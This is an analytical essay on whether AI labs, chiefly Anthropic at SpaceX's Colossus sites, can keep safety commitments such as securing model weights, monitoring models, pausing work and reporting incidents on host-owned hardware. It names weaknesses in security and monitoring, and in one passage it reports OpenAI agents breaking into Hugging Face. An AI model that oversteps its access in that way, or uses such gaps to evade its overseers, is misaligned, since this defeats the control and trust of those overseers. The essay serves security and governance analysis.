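# Can an AI lab keep its safety commitments on computers owned by parties who reject them?

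## What labs promise, and whose computers they run on

Frontier AI labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable AI models. Most have published safety commitments, in which they promise to guard their models against theft, monitor how the models behave and how people use them, hold back when the risk grows too large, and report serious incidents. Few labs own all the computers on which they would have to keep these promises. The rest rent from hosts, the companies that own or operate the machines, which may not have made similar promises and may even sell competing models.

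The problem became concrete in May 2026, when Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, began renting the Colossus data centers from SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. SpaceX also owns xAI, which develops the rival model Grok.

### Weights, training and inference

A large language model consists mostly of numbers called model weights, and a frontier model has hundreds of billions of them or more. To answer a user, a computer converts the user's text into numbers, combines them with the weights in a long series of multiplications and additions, and calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text. It picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Engineers call this inference. Training comes first and uses the same arithmetic, followed by a correction. The computer predicts the next piece of an existing text, compares its prediction with the real continuation,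 and adjusts the weights slightly so that the error would have been smaller. A lab repeats this over trillions of pieces of text for weeks or months, using tens of thousands of GPUs, the chips that do the arithmetic.

Producing a model's weights is slow and very expensive, but copying them is quick and cheap. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. Anyone who copies that file can run the model on other computers without the lab, and with a little further training can usually remove the refusals the lab trained into it. The lab cannot take the copy back or monitor what it does.

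Inference also creates more places from which someone might take the weights. A lab with millions of users keeps a complete copy in the memory of every group of machines that answers requests, so a big data center holds many copies at once. Encryption protects the weights on a disk or in transit, but a chip ordinarily has to work on them unencrypted. A lab that rents computers for inference therefore puts usable copies of its weights in someone else's building.

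### Who controls what in a rented data center

How exposed the weights are depends partly on how the lab rents the computers. If the lab rents virtual machines, the host runs a program called a hypervisor that divides each physical machine into several virtual ones, assigns memory to each, and can normally read that memory. If the lab rents bare-metal machines, it gets whole physical machines and runs its own software directly on them.

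| Layer | Bare-metal rental | Virtual-machine rental |
|---|---|---|
| Building: doors, cameras, racks | Host | Host |
| Power and cooling | Host | Host |
| Network | Host owns the cables and switches; the lab can encrypt its traffic | The same, and the host's software also routes traffic between virtual machines |
| Machines: chips, memory, drives, firmware | Host owns and repairs them; the lab uses them whole | Host owns, repairs and divides them |
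| Hypervisor | None, or the lab's own | Host |
| Operating system, model software, weights, logs | Lab | Lab, in memory that the host's hypervisor can normally read |

Bare metal removes the host's easiest way to see the lab's work, but several others remain. A server's main board usually carries a management controller, a small separate computer that lets the owner restart the machine or replace its firmware, the low-level software that starts the hardware. The host's technicians also need physical access to the machines, because hardware breaks often at this scale. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on some 16,000 GPUs in 2024, it counted 419 unplanned interruptions in 54 days, most of them from hardware faults. At a site with twenty times as many chips, technicians will have good reason to open cabinets every day.

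SpaceX said in a stock-market filing that it supplies Anthropic with GPUs "backed by hyperscale-class CPUs, exabyte-scale storage and high-speed networking". The investment newsletter robonomics reproduced the filing in *SpaceX*. The list is compatible with either form of rental, but it shows that the disks and the network belong to the host along with the chips.

### What the labs promise now

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework use different terms but describe similar plans. Each lab names capabilities that would make a model dangerous, such as substantial help with biological weapons or the ability to automate AI research, and tests new models for them. Each promises to tighten security around a model's weights and strengthen safeguards against misuse if the model crosses a threshold. In practice, these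 safeguards include filters and monitoring. Since January 2026, a California law has also required the largest developers to publish such a framework, comply with it, and report critical safety incidents to the state, so part of what began as a voluntary promise is now legally binding.

Anthropic has weakened its promise to stop. In the first version of its policy, in 2023, it promised to pause training more powerful models whenever its safeguards had not kept up. In version 3, from February 2026, it dropped the commitment to pause regardless of what its competitors do, reasoning that the world might be no safer if one careful lab paused while others continued. It still makes a narrower promise, to delay when it believes it has a significant lead and the risk of catastrophe is serious. Anthropic now separates what it will do by itself from what it recommends to the whole industry, and it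 promises a public roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

For a lab on rented hardware, this shifts the emphasis from pausing to reporting. A lab can order a pause while knowing little about its host, but to write an honest risk report it must know who could access its weights, and the owner of the building holds much of that information. It is also debatable how much Anthropic itself values its promises. After a close reading of the company's registration for a stock-market listing, Mowshowitz (2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*) thought that Anthropic was playing down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

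### Anthropic moves into Colossus

Anthropic went to SpaceX because it had run short of computers, and its immediate need was for inference. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that revenue and usage had grown at an annualized rate of 80 times in the first quarter of 2026, when the company had planned for 10, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). Customers were running into usage limits. On May 6, Anthropic announced that it would take all the capacity of Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, which would add more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs within the month. It lifted its five-hour caps for most paying subscribers the same day, according to Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026).

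SpaceX had its own reasons for renting out Colossus 1. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had struggled to connect it to its other data centers because of delays on the links and mismatched chips. SpaceX's AI business had also lost $2.469 billion in a single quarter, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*, which compares that loss with the new income.

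Anthropic's and xAI's models were at first supposed to run on separate supercomputers, and Axios reported on May 7 that xAI would continue at Colossus 2. Two weeks later SpaceX filed its S-1, the registration statement American companies submit before selling shares to the public, and in it described Anthropic's capacity as lying "across COLOSSUS and COLOSSUS II". The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted this passage and the sentence before it, in which SpaceX wrote that it was training Grok 5 at Colossus II. Anthropic thus rents computers at the site where its host was training a direct competitor to Claude. This doesn't mean the labs share machines, but both are under the same site management.

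SpaceX's final prospectus, dated June 12, put the total at about 325,000 GPUs and the price at $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee for May and June 2026. If Anthropic has all of Colossus 1, about 95,000 of those chips must be in Colossus II, robonomics estimated.

By October the deal had grown beyond that description. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26, and the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared its terms with SpaceX's in *Anthropic and SpaceX*. Anthropic wrote that it had "entered into and amended several agreements" with SpaceX's AI subsidiary between May and October. It had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion through agreements that run into 2029, at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December. Either side may leave on 90 days' notice after an initial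 period.

The monthly price had risen about two and a half times since June, to $3.1 billion. The number of chips this buys can only be estimated. In June Anthropic was paying about $3,850 per GPU per month, and at that rate the new price would cover about 800,000 GPUs. Google pays SpaceX more than twice as much per chip under a separate contract. If Anthropic's added capacity cost what Google's does, the total would be nearer 550,000. On either assumption, Anthropic now rents well beyond the single data center announced in May. Musk said in November that Anthropic could seek another 10 gigawatts, according to International Business Times UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* (2026). That would be more than thirty times the power of Colossus 1.

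### The other landlords

SpaceX is one of many hosts. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, listed the largest from a draft of Anthropic's filing: $111 billion of commitments to Google Cloud, $110 billion to Amazon, $31 billion to Microsoft, and up to $86 billion to Nscale and Lambda, two firms that rent out computing capacity and build no frontier models. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic put its commitments of every kind at about $895.4 billion in the amended filing of November 2. SpaceX's share is roughly 13 percent of that total if Anthropic spends the full $120.5 billion.

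That percentage understates how much Anthropic currently relies on SpaceX, since many of the other commitments are for capacity that does not exist yet. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $9.86 billion, including $5.0 billion for short-term capacity from a supplier it did not name. SpaceX booked $5.03 billion in the same quarter from a "Customer B", which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors noted the match but declined to treat it as proof that the two sums are the same money. If they are, about half of what Anthropic spent on computing that quarter went to SpaceX, which owns Grok. SpaceX may still have supplied less than half of the capacity, because Anthropic also disclosed that it pays significantly more for short-term capacity than for long-term capacity.

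Anthropic plans to replace the expensive short-term capacity, and Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reported that it intends to set up its own data centers. But its Anthropic Direct program consists of leased chips in dedicated facilities. A dedicated building keeps other tenants out and may give the lab far more control over physical access and staff, but another party still owns what the lab leases.

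Anthropic is not unusual in renting from a competitor. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all develop models that compete with Claude, though Google and Amazon are also investors in Anthropic and would lose money if it were harmed. OpenAI turned to Google's cloud for capacity in 2025. Even Google, which has one of the largest fleets of data centers in the world, will pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 through June 2029 for about 110,000 GPUs, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Pay SpaceX $920 Million A Month For Nvidia GPU Capacity* (2026). SpaceX disclosed that the customer keeps ownership of its AI models and data under this contract. Ownership determines who may lawfully use the weights, but not who is able to read them. Reflection AI, a smaller American lab, also rents from SpaceX, for $150 million a month through 2029, according to Constantin's *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*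 (2026).

### Three meanings of "reject"

A host can reject a lab's safety commitments in three senses, and they call for different remedies.

In the plainest sense, a host rejects a lab's safety commitments if it is not bound by them. Anthropic's policy binds only Anthropic, so SpaceX, Amazon and Google have no duties under it until a contract imposes some part of it on them. Every host rejects its tenants' commitments in this sense, even if it admires them. The remedy is a contract clause or a technical barrier that works without the host's consent.

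A host may also think the commitment is mistaken, or that the lab is the wrong party to judge what is safe. Musk's record suggests that he takes the danger seriously. He helped found OpenAI in 2015 because he was worried about advanced AI, signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models, and supported a California AI safety bill in 2024 that most of the industry opposed. In August 2025, xAI published a risk management framework and signed the safety and security chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, while objecting to the rest of the code as harmful to innovation. But in July 2025, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had sharply and publicly criticized xAI's safety practices after it released Grok 4 without the safety report that other labs customarily publish.

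Musk and Anthropic differ mostly over what makes a model safe. Musk has long argued that an AI which seeks the truth above all will be good for humanity, and SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026) calls the company's product a "truth-seeking frontier model". His attacks on Claude, quoted in the title of International Business Times UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026), were about the values he saw in the model. Then in May 2026 he said that Anthropic's people had impressed him, though he also claimed that SpaceX had the right to take the computers back if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. The host therefore has its own views on safety and the means to act on them. Musk held 84.3 percent of SpaceX's votes before its shares went on sale and expected to keep over 83 percent afterwards, so a change in his opinion could quickly become company policy. A lab with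 a contract running into 2029 would be unwise to assume that his opinion of it, good or bad, will last.

In the last sense, the host has an interest in the lab's commitment failing. A rival with a copy of Claude's weights would save years of work and a fortune in training costs. Even without the weights, a rival host could learn something from when and how heavily the lab uses its machines. SpaceX stands to gain in this way far more than Lambda, which has no model to improve. A commitment to report incidents can also run against the interest of a host that isn't a rival, since any host would have reason to keep quiet about a leak that its own staff or equipment caused.

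SpaceX has to weigh the gain from a breach against the rent it could lose. It now earns more than half its revenue by renting computing power to Anthropic and Google, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, and Musk has warned that renting the machines out might prove more profitable than using them to develop new AI. At full rates the two tenants would pay about $12 billion a quarter, not far short of the $14.6 billion that all of SpaceX took in during the third quarter of 2026. A theft that came to light would put all of that rent at risk. This gives SpaceX as a company a strong reason to behave well, as long as it expects the tenants to stay and to find out about any theft. It gives a much weaker reason to an individual technician who has a grudge or someone willing to buy what they steal.

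## Which promises depend on the owner of the hardware

A host has more power over some of a lab's promises than over others. SpaceX's staff could copy Claude's weights without Anthropic's help, but they could not make Anthropic release a model that had failed its safety tests. A lab therefore has to work out what each commitment requires from the owner of the machines before it signs a rental contract.

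### Four questions for each promise

1. Can the host break the promise alone? It can if its staff could bring about the harm the lab promised to prevent, without any help or mistake from the lab.
2. Can the host prevent the lab from keeping the promise? Here the host withholds something the lab needs, such as computing power, records or entry to the building.
3. Would the lab notice?
4. Could the lab prove that it had kept the promise? A regulator or customer would have to be able to check without simply taking the lab's word for it.

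A contract with penalties may be enough to deter the host from breaches the lab would notice. Penalties do little to deter breaches the lab wouldn't notice, so it needs a technical barrier against those or has to keep the work at risk off the host's machines. If the host can only withhold computing capacity or records, the lab can keep spare capacity and copies of the records elsewhere.

The questions concern what the host can do, whatever its intentions. They are more useful when applied to a promise's purpose than to its wording, because labs mostly promise precautions and seldom results. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve on" its existing protections against people seeking help with chemical or biological weapons, but says it can't guarantee success against attackers who keep adapting. If a technician at a rented site copied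 the model's weights, Anthropic might have kept this promise as worded, but the technician would still have a model that could help build such weapons.

### Claude's weights at Colossus

The promise to guard model weights is an example of how to apply the questions. Anthropic (2026) describes the security controls it was planning in October 2024, many of them already in place by then. They include requiring more than one person to approve access to the weights, collecting security logs centrally, and planting fake weight files as traps for intruders.

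SpaceX could break this promise without Anthropic's help. Its staff could go through the hypervisor on virtual machines, or through the management controller or the hardware itself on bare metal. The approval rule restrains people who use Anthropic's systems, so it wouldn't stop a SpaceX technician with physical access to the servers. Confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory while a chip works on it, can make such a theft much harder, so a lab that uses it should reassess whether the hardware's owner could break the promise alone.

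SpaceX could also prevent Anthropic from taking some of its listed precautions, such as searching physical premises for hidden surveillance equipment and intruders, and staging break-ins to test security. Anthropic can do these things in its own offices, but at Colossus it would need SpaceX's permission. Without that permission, it could still encrypt its disks and limit what its own employees can access.

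Anthropic probably wouldn't notice a careful theft. Its logs and traps cover the systems it runs, and they don't detect someone reading memory from beneath the operating system. Copying a whole drive without opening its files wouldn't set off a trap either. Anthropic would see a drive disappear or a machine restart, but it could mistake either for one of the roughly one hundred interruptions Colossus 1 would have each day at the rate Meta recorded for Llama 3.

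Anthropic could show an auditor its own rules, logs and drills. To prove that nobody at SpaceX had copied the weights, it would also need SpaceX's records of who entered the building, which cabinets they opened and what the administrators did, along with some reason to trust those records. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it has followed its policy, but the reviewer checks procedures, "not substantive outcomes", so Anthropic could pass even after an undetected theft.

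### The main commitments compared

The table below applies the same questions to the main kinds of commitment that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind make. It covers the case where the lab runs its own software on rented machines without confidential computing and someone at the host is willing to act against the lab.

| Promise | Can the host break it alone? | Can the host prevent the lab from keeping it? | Would the lab notice? | Could the lab prove it? |
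|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the weights secret | Yes | Partly, by refusing inspections | Often not | Only its own precautions |
| Monitor internal use and keep full records | Yes, by altering records it holds | Yes, by withholding them | Gaps in its own logs, usually; gaps in the host's, often not | Only for its own logs |
| Report incidents | No | Yes, by hiding evidence | Only if it learns of the incident another way | That it reported, but not that it reported everything |
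| Filter misuse | Only by altering the lab's software or running a copied model | Only by stopping the service as well | On its own service, usually; for a copy, no | Largely, through outside testers |
| Pause or delay work | Only by continuing the work with a copied model | Rarely | For its own jobs, yes; for a copy, no | Partly; the host's power records would help |
| Test models before release | Only by tampering with the tests | It can delay the tests, but the lab can delay the release | Usually, by repeating tests elsewhere | Largely, through outside testers |
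| Train models to refuse dangerous requests | Only by altering or copying the weights | No, though it can delay training | On its own service, usually; for a copy, no | Largely, through outside testers |
| Publish risk reports | No | Partly, through a confidentiality clause | Yes | That it published, but not that the report is complete |

Several rows mention a "copied model" or "copy" because a thief who has the weights can run the model without the lab's filters and ignore its pauses. Google DeepMind gives this reason for its security measures in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which says a leak of the weights could let people remove "any safeguards trained into or deployed with the model". A lab that can't protect its weights on a host's machines should therefore treat its promises about filters and pauses as weakened too.

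### Promises a lab can largely keep by itself

As long as the weights stay secret, a lab needs little from its host to control how its models behave. The lab trains the model to refuse certain requests, and this training is stored in the weights, so it works on any computer. Misuse filters are separate programs, often smaller AI models, that check what users ask and what the main model answers. They may run on the host's machines, but the lab can test them from outside by posing as a customer and sending requests they should block. It can also set up its service to stop answering whenever the filters stop working, including when the host disables them.

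The lab also mostly controls testing and release. OpenAI promises in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) to run a set of automated evaluations on every covered model before deployment, and Google DeepMind promises a similar assessment before it first releases a new frontier model. A host could delay the tests by withholding machines, but the lab can then delay the release. Outside testers make the results easier to believe because they can question the model themselves. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on independent external testing.

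A lab can usually stop its own work without the host's consent. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model earns rewards for success at tasks, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. OpenAI did this after its agents had broken into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and early signs had suggested that its Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. At that level, OpenAI's framework requires it to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed in September that Astra was the company's first model to reach the level. OpenAI has since set up a way to stop a model's output in research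 work within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Stopping a model that quickly requires the lab's orders to reach the machines, so the lab still depends a little on the host's network.

The host has no direct say in what a lab publishes, but a confidentiality clause in the rental contract could keep facts about the host's security from the public. Anthropic promises a risk report every three to six months, but its policy allows it to remove material from the public version to comply with "contractual obligations with third parties". It promises to disclose that each redaction exists and aims to give a brief reason.

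### Promises that need the host's help

A lab can record what its own staff and models do on rented machines, but much of what happens beneath its operating system appears only in the host's records. Anthropic plans to collect and keep logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behavior by people or models, a state it calls "eyes on everything". OpenAI lists recording everything its AI agents do in an "uneditable database" as a possible safeguard. Neither lab's own logs would reliably show that a technician had changed a machine's firmware or opened its cabinet. If Anthropic moves development work to Colossus, it will need SpaceX's records to see everything that matters there.

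Monitoring also takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI's new system checks a model's internal activity at every token, or piece of text, that the model produces, and passes anything suspicious to more powerful AI systems to investigate. OpenAI estimates that this takes about 20 percent as much computing power as running the models being monitored. If a host cut a lab's capacity, the lab could still monitor all its models by running fewer of them, but it would have to choose between monitoring and serving some of its paying customers.

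If the host cuts off service, the lab can still keep many of its safety promises, because a model that isn't running can't help anyone build a weapon. The cutoff does more damage if the lab is investigating an incident and needs logs stored on the host's machines. The lab may also have to postpone safety tests and research it had reserved capacity for.

The more of an incident that happens on the host's side, the more a lab depends on the host to be able to report it. Google DeepMind aims to tell governments if one of its models reaches a critical capability level and poses a serious, unmitigated risk to the public, and it can find this out through its own tests. But a lab may depend on the host to learn of a theft by the host's staff. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, lists several ways the company might learn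 of a safety incident, including automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators and the press. It doesn't list the companies that house OpenAI's computers, although they may be the first to know. Even where the law requires a lab to report incidents, the lab can't report one that the host has hidden from it.

### What the frameworks say about hosts

None of the three labs specifies in its framework what it will require of the companies it rents computers from, though each addresses related issues in its own way.

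Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, is responsible for reviewing "major contracts (e.g., deployment partnerships)" for consistency with it. The deal with SpaceX is surely a major contract, even though Anthropic's example concerns deployment. But the policy doesn't require the officer to publish what the review found. The controls Anthropic planned in 2024 included regular audits of its "cloud environments" to catch setup errors. These audits help if Anthropic's engineers leave a system exposed, but they help much less if the owner of the cloud has its own access.

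In its recommendations for the whole industry, Anthropic says that once models can automate AI research, developers should defend their weights against the strongest plausible attackers "who are not bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime". Companies inside such a regime would not have to treat each other as threats, but no such regime exists yet. By this standard, Anthropic should therefore treat a rival host such as SpaceX as a possible thief, whatever it thinks of the company's character. However, Anthropic has not bound itself to the standard. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that since February 2026 the level of security meant to stop theft by states has appeared only among these industry-wide recommendations, and that Anthropic still largely evaluates its own work. There is a separate dispute over whether a host's employees count as insiders, against whom Anthropic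 promises less protection.

OpenAI comes closest to mentioning the host's building. Its Preparedness Framework lists "physical and datacenter security" among its layers of defense and calls for continuous vetting of third-party suppliers, though under a heading about the software supply chain. In the governance framework, OpenAI adds that access controls and inspections protect its "hosting infrastructure", but doesn't say who owns that infrastructure or who inspects it. If the host owns and inspects it, OpenAI depends on another company to keep this promise. OpenAI also promises to encrypt unreleased weights "at rest and in transit", which doesn't cover the time when a chip is processing them.

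OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require inference providers, which it defines as "services that host and run AI models", to secure the systems they control. A company that rents out bare-metal servers could argue that it falls outside this definition because its customer runs the models.

In its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind seems to assume that its models will always run on Google's own computers. It relies on "Google's common security infrastructure" and promises to test that infrastructure for weaknesses. It mentions stronger data center security only in a footnote, as one of the measures that might protect a model able to automate AI research. This made sense for a company with its own data centers, but Google now also rents GPUs from SpaceX. The framework doesn't require Google to disclose whether it runs Gemini models on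 those GPUs, so outsiders would have to ask Google how well it protects its weights at a SpaceX site. The framework also lets Google accept less than the recommended level of security if Google judges the protection adequate. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the latest version, found that the company still relies on its own judgment with little outside accountability.

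## Do the host's own staff count as attackers?

A lab can't defend its model weights against everyone, so it has to decide which attackers its security promises cover. Stopping an amateur hacker costs little, but stopping a foreign intelligence service may cost billions and slow down every researcher in the company. The people who run a rented data center are hard to classify. They hold keys and passwords, much as a lab's employees do, but the lab didn't hire them and can't fire them. In November 2025 Anthropic and one of its critics argued publicly over whether Anthropic's policy covered such people, and Anthropic has kept the disputed wording.

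### RAND's scale of attackers

Much of the vocabulary comes from RAND, an American research institute. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues (2024) sorted attackers into five grades by the people, time and money they can spend on one operation and the equipment and access they start with. They matched each grade with a security level, from SL1 to SL5, that would probably stop it. To do this, they identified 38 distinct ways to steal weights and estimated how feasible each would be for each grade of attacker, according to a summary of the same name by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

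| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough upper limit of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking institutions, in their ordinary operations | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million |
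| SL5 | The most capable of those institutions, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 experts, several years, $1 billion |

Insiders share a grade with crime syndicates because access can replace money and skill. An employee who can already open the right cabinet doesn't need a team of ten. A technician at a rented data center fits in the same grade, but a host acting as a company is harder to grade. SpaceX could put far more than ten professionals and $1 million into a theft, though it lacks a government's legal protection and power to intercept communications. It also controls the building from the start, while a foreign intelligence service would have to gain that control.

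Researchers have since developed SL5, the top of the scale. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), written with frontier labs and government partners, starts with the requirements that take years to prepare, such as constructing facilities and buying hardware, so that labs could still reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. For physical security, it builds on the US rules for rooms that hold classified material. A lab that rents a finished building gets whatever security the owner built in, and xAI says it built Colossus 1 in 122 days. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that private firms can't provide SL5, because it would take isolated facilities at secure locations and because each further layer of protection costs the firm much more while most of the benefit goes to society.

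RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies the same five levels to research ideas. It lists 44 ways to steal such ideas and notes that a thief may need only a short conversation or a look at a screen. A host's engineers could therefore learn something valuable about Claude without copying the weights.

### What Anthropic promised in 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic began protecting its strongest models under its own AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, which differs from RAND's similarly named SL3. ASL-3 required Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

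In its report on the new safeguards, Anthropic promised to resist activist hackers, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, basic insiders, and states that attack many targets at once. It did not promise to resist states that target Anthropic specifically, sophisticated insiders, or insiders working for a state. The policy also exempted about ten other groups that have resources like a state's and can build attacks from software flaws nobody else knows about.

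The dispute depended on how Anthropic defined two kinds of insider in version 2.2 of its policy. A basic insider has no access, permanent or temporary, to systems that process model weights. A sophisticated insider has permanent access to such systems or can request temporary access. Anthropic did not specify who employs either kind of insider.

Anthropic had widened the exemption on May 14, eight days before it put ASL-3 into effect. Until then, the exemption had covered only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic explained in the policy's changelog that it was mainly worried about large numbers of people getting an unguarded model and using it to make weapons. It thought they were more likely to do so with a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past a model's safeguards on almost any question, than by stealing the weights. It also thought the "relatively small number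 of employees" who might be able to steal the weights didn't change the risk much. This reasoning works for Anthropic's own engineers, but less well for the staff of several cloud companies, who don't work for Anthropic and aren't obviously few in number.

Anthropic required partners running its models to have equivalent security controls, including protection against their own insiders, logs for auditors, and an approval process for access. But in its analysis of how an attack might happen, Anthropic treated cloud companies as suppliers that someone might hack to reach it, and the physical attacks it described were break-ins at offices and pressure on employees. It didn't discuss the possibility that a host might itself commit the theft.

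### The argument over the word "insider"

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, thought this omission put Anthropic in breach of its own policy. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (Habryka, 2025) starts from the company's promise to resist corporate espionage teams, which he took to include any at Google, Amazon and Microsoft. All three companies run Claude in many ordinary data centers. If a senior executive at one of them ordered a theft, he argued, the company's team could adjust the access logs or send a new copy of Claude to a machine of its choice, and would have almost unlimited time with the hardware. He thought a competent team could then extract the weights without too much difficulty. He wanted to know whether Anthropic's policy meant anything, though he didn't think the company was being especially reckless.

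Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every environment where it deployed its models, with no exceptions for the cloud companies, but that he couldn't discuss particular partnerships. Holden Karnofsky, who works on the policy at Anthropic, replied that the attack Habryka described was outside the policy's scope because of the May 14 change. He read "insiders" as including people at a cloud company who have authorized access. He cited an official US definition of insider threats that seemed to support this reading, and argued that everyone with authorized access poses similar security problems. He added that a company has its own reasons to keep this group small and vetted.

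Karnofsky's last point is weaker for a host than for a lab. Anthropic decides which of its own engineers may handle the weights, vets them, and can withdraw their access the same day. At a rented site, the host hires and vets the staff. Anthropic can require good vetting in the contract, but it has to rely on the host to do it.

Habryka estimated that 2,000 to 3,000 people would be sophisticated insiders under Karnofsky's definition, whereas he and the readers he had consulted had imagined 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorized access to the weights, and thought that Anthropic's staff would outnumber the outsiders in the group. But Habryka was counting everyone who could get to the machines, physically or over the network, while Karnofsky was counting people with permission to handle the weights. Karnofsky admitted that he didn't know why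 the policy referred to access to "systems" instead.

If access to the machines is enough to make someone a sophisticated insider, Anthropic never promised to stop a host's technicians or executives, and its exemption covers many strangers. If a sophisticated insider must also have permission to handle the weights, the exemption doesn't cover most of those strangers. A team of them working for a rival would then be a corporate espionage team of the kind Anthropic promised to resist, and Anthropic would be keeping its promise only if the team would find the weights very hard to extract. Karnofsky guessed that it would, but said he wasn't confident.

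There is some evidence for his guess. Amazon designed its Nitro servers so that its own operators cannot log in and read a customer's data, and NCC Group, a security consultancy, reviewed the design and found no gaps in that claim. This should stop a curious administrator, but it was not meant to address what a team could do with the hardware itself, which was Habryka's concern.

Taken literally, the policy's definition favors Anthropic, since a technician with a key to the server hall has access to systems that process weights. But Habryka has the better case on what the public would have understood. Few people who read a promise to resist corporate espionage would guess that it doesn't cover the companies best placed to commit it. He proposed that Anthropic openly exempt its major compute providers, choose a word other than "insider", or at least define "insider". Karnofsky said he would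 push for a clarification in the next version.

### Would a company order such a theft?

Habryka put the chance that at least one of Google, Amazon and Microsoft had an espionage team capable of taking a competitor's weights in this way at about 50 percent, and the chance that any of them would think it worth trying within the next year at about 6 percent. These are one informed person's guesses, with no calculation behind them. If the 6 percent figure were right and stayed the same each year, the chance over a three-year lease would be about 17 percent.

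Karnofsky was skeptical that these companies have teams for stealing from their partners, or that executives would approve such a plan, at least until AI becomes far more capable. Max Hodak, an entrepreneur who argued with Habryka on X, put the chance of such a theft close to zero. He thought it would be a felony that could send executives to prison and permanently damage the company, so nobody would treat it as an ordinary business risk. He cited the Defend Trade Secrets Act, which lets a victim sue, but the criminal penalties come from an older law, the Economic Espionage Act. They are up to ten years in prison for stealing trade secrets, or fifteen if the theft is meant to benefit a foreign government.

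Habryka answered with an example in which 30 percent of Microsoft's market value depends on having the best model, a theft makes having it 10 percentage points more likely, and the chance of being caught is 10 percent. On average the theft would add 3 percent to the company's value, so it would pay unless getting caught cost more than 30 percent of that value. He also pointed to Volkswagen, whose staff cheated on emissions tests for years for a smaller prize than a frontier model. The cheating eventually cost the company more than 30 billion euros.

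The calculation leaves out the people who would have to do the work. A company's shareholders might gain from the gamble, but the executive who gave the order and the engineers who carried it out would be risking prison for a benefit that went mostly to others. They would also need to use the weights without alerting colleagues, who might talk. This kind of fear didn't hold the engineers at Volkswagen back for long, because they could tell themselves that they were fixing a technical problem. Someone copying Claude off a customer's server would probably find it harder to think of the work as routine.

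The two sides also disagreed about what the promise was for. Karnofsky said that at the current level of AI he was mostly worried about terrorists acting alone or in small groups, and a cloud executive with a stolen copy of Claude is unlikely to build a bioweapon. People who worry about companies racing to build stronger AI see theft by a rival as one of the main dangers, because it would let the least careful company catch up with the most advanced one.

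### The current policy and a rival host

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 but did not settle this question. It removed the list of attackers from the policy and instead described the scope of ASL-3 in its first Risk Report. In that report, Anthropic still aims to stop corporate espionage and still exempts sophisticated insiders, meaning "insiders who have persistent access to systems that process model weights". Anthropic again did not specify who employs these insiders, so a reader can make the same two arguments about SpaceX's staff that Habryka and Karnofsky made about Amazon's.

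In the policy's current version, from July, Anthropic recommends stricter security for the whole industry. It says that once AI can automate research, developers should have security roughly in line with RAND's SL4, and that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access shouldn't be able to do much more harm. Its examples of insiders are a company's employees and contractors, up to its chief executive, and again don't include the host's staff.

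Anthropic published its second Risk Report in August, three months after it moved into Colossus. The report's scope was the same, according to the security blog ai.rud.is in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic acknowledged that its weights were getting harder to protect, in part because it kept adding computing capacity from providers whose security was not equally mature. It also expected thieves to become more interested in the weights as it made its models harder to exploit in other ways. That expectation undercuts its reasoning of May 2025, when it set insiders aside because jailbreaks were the easier route.

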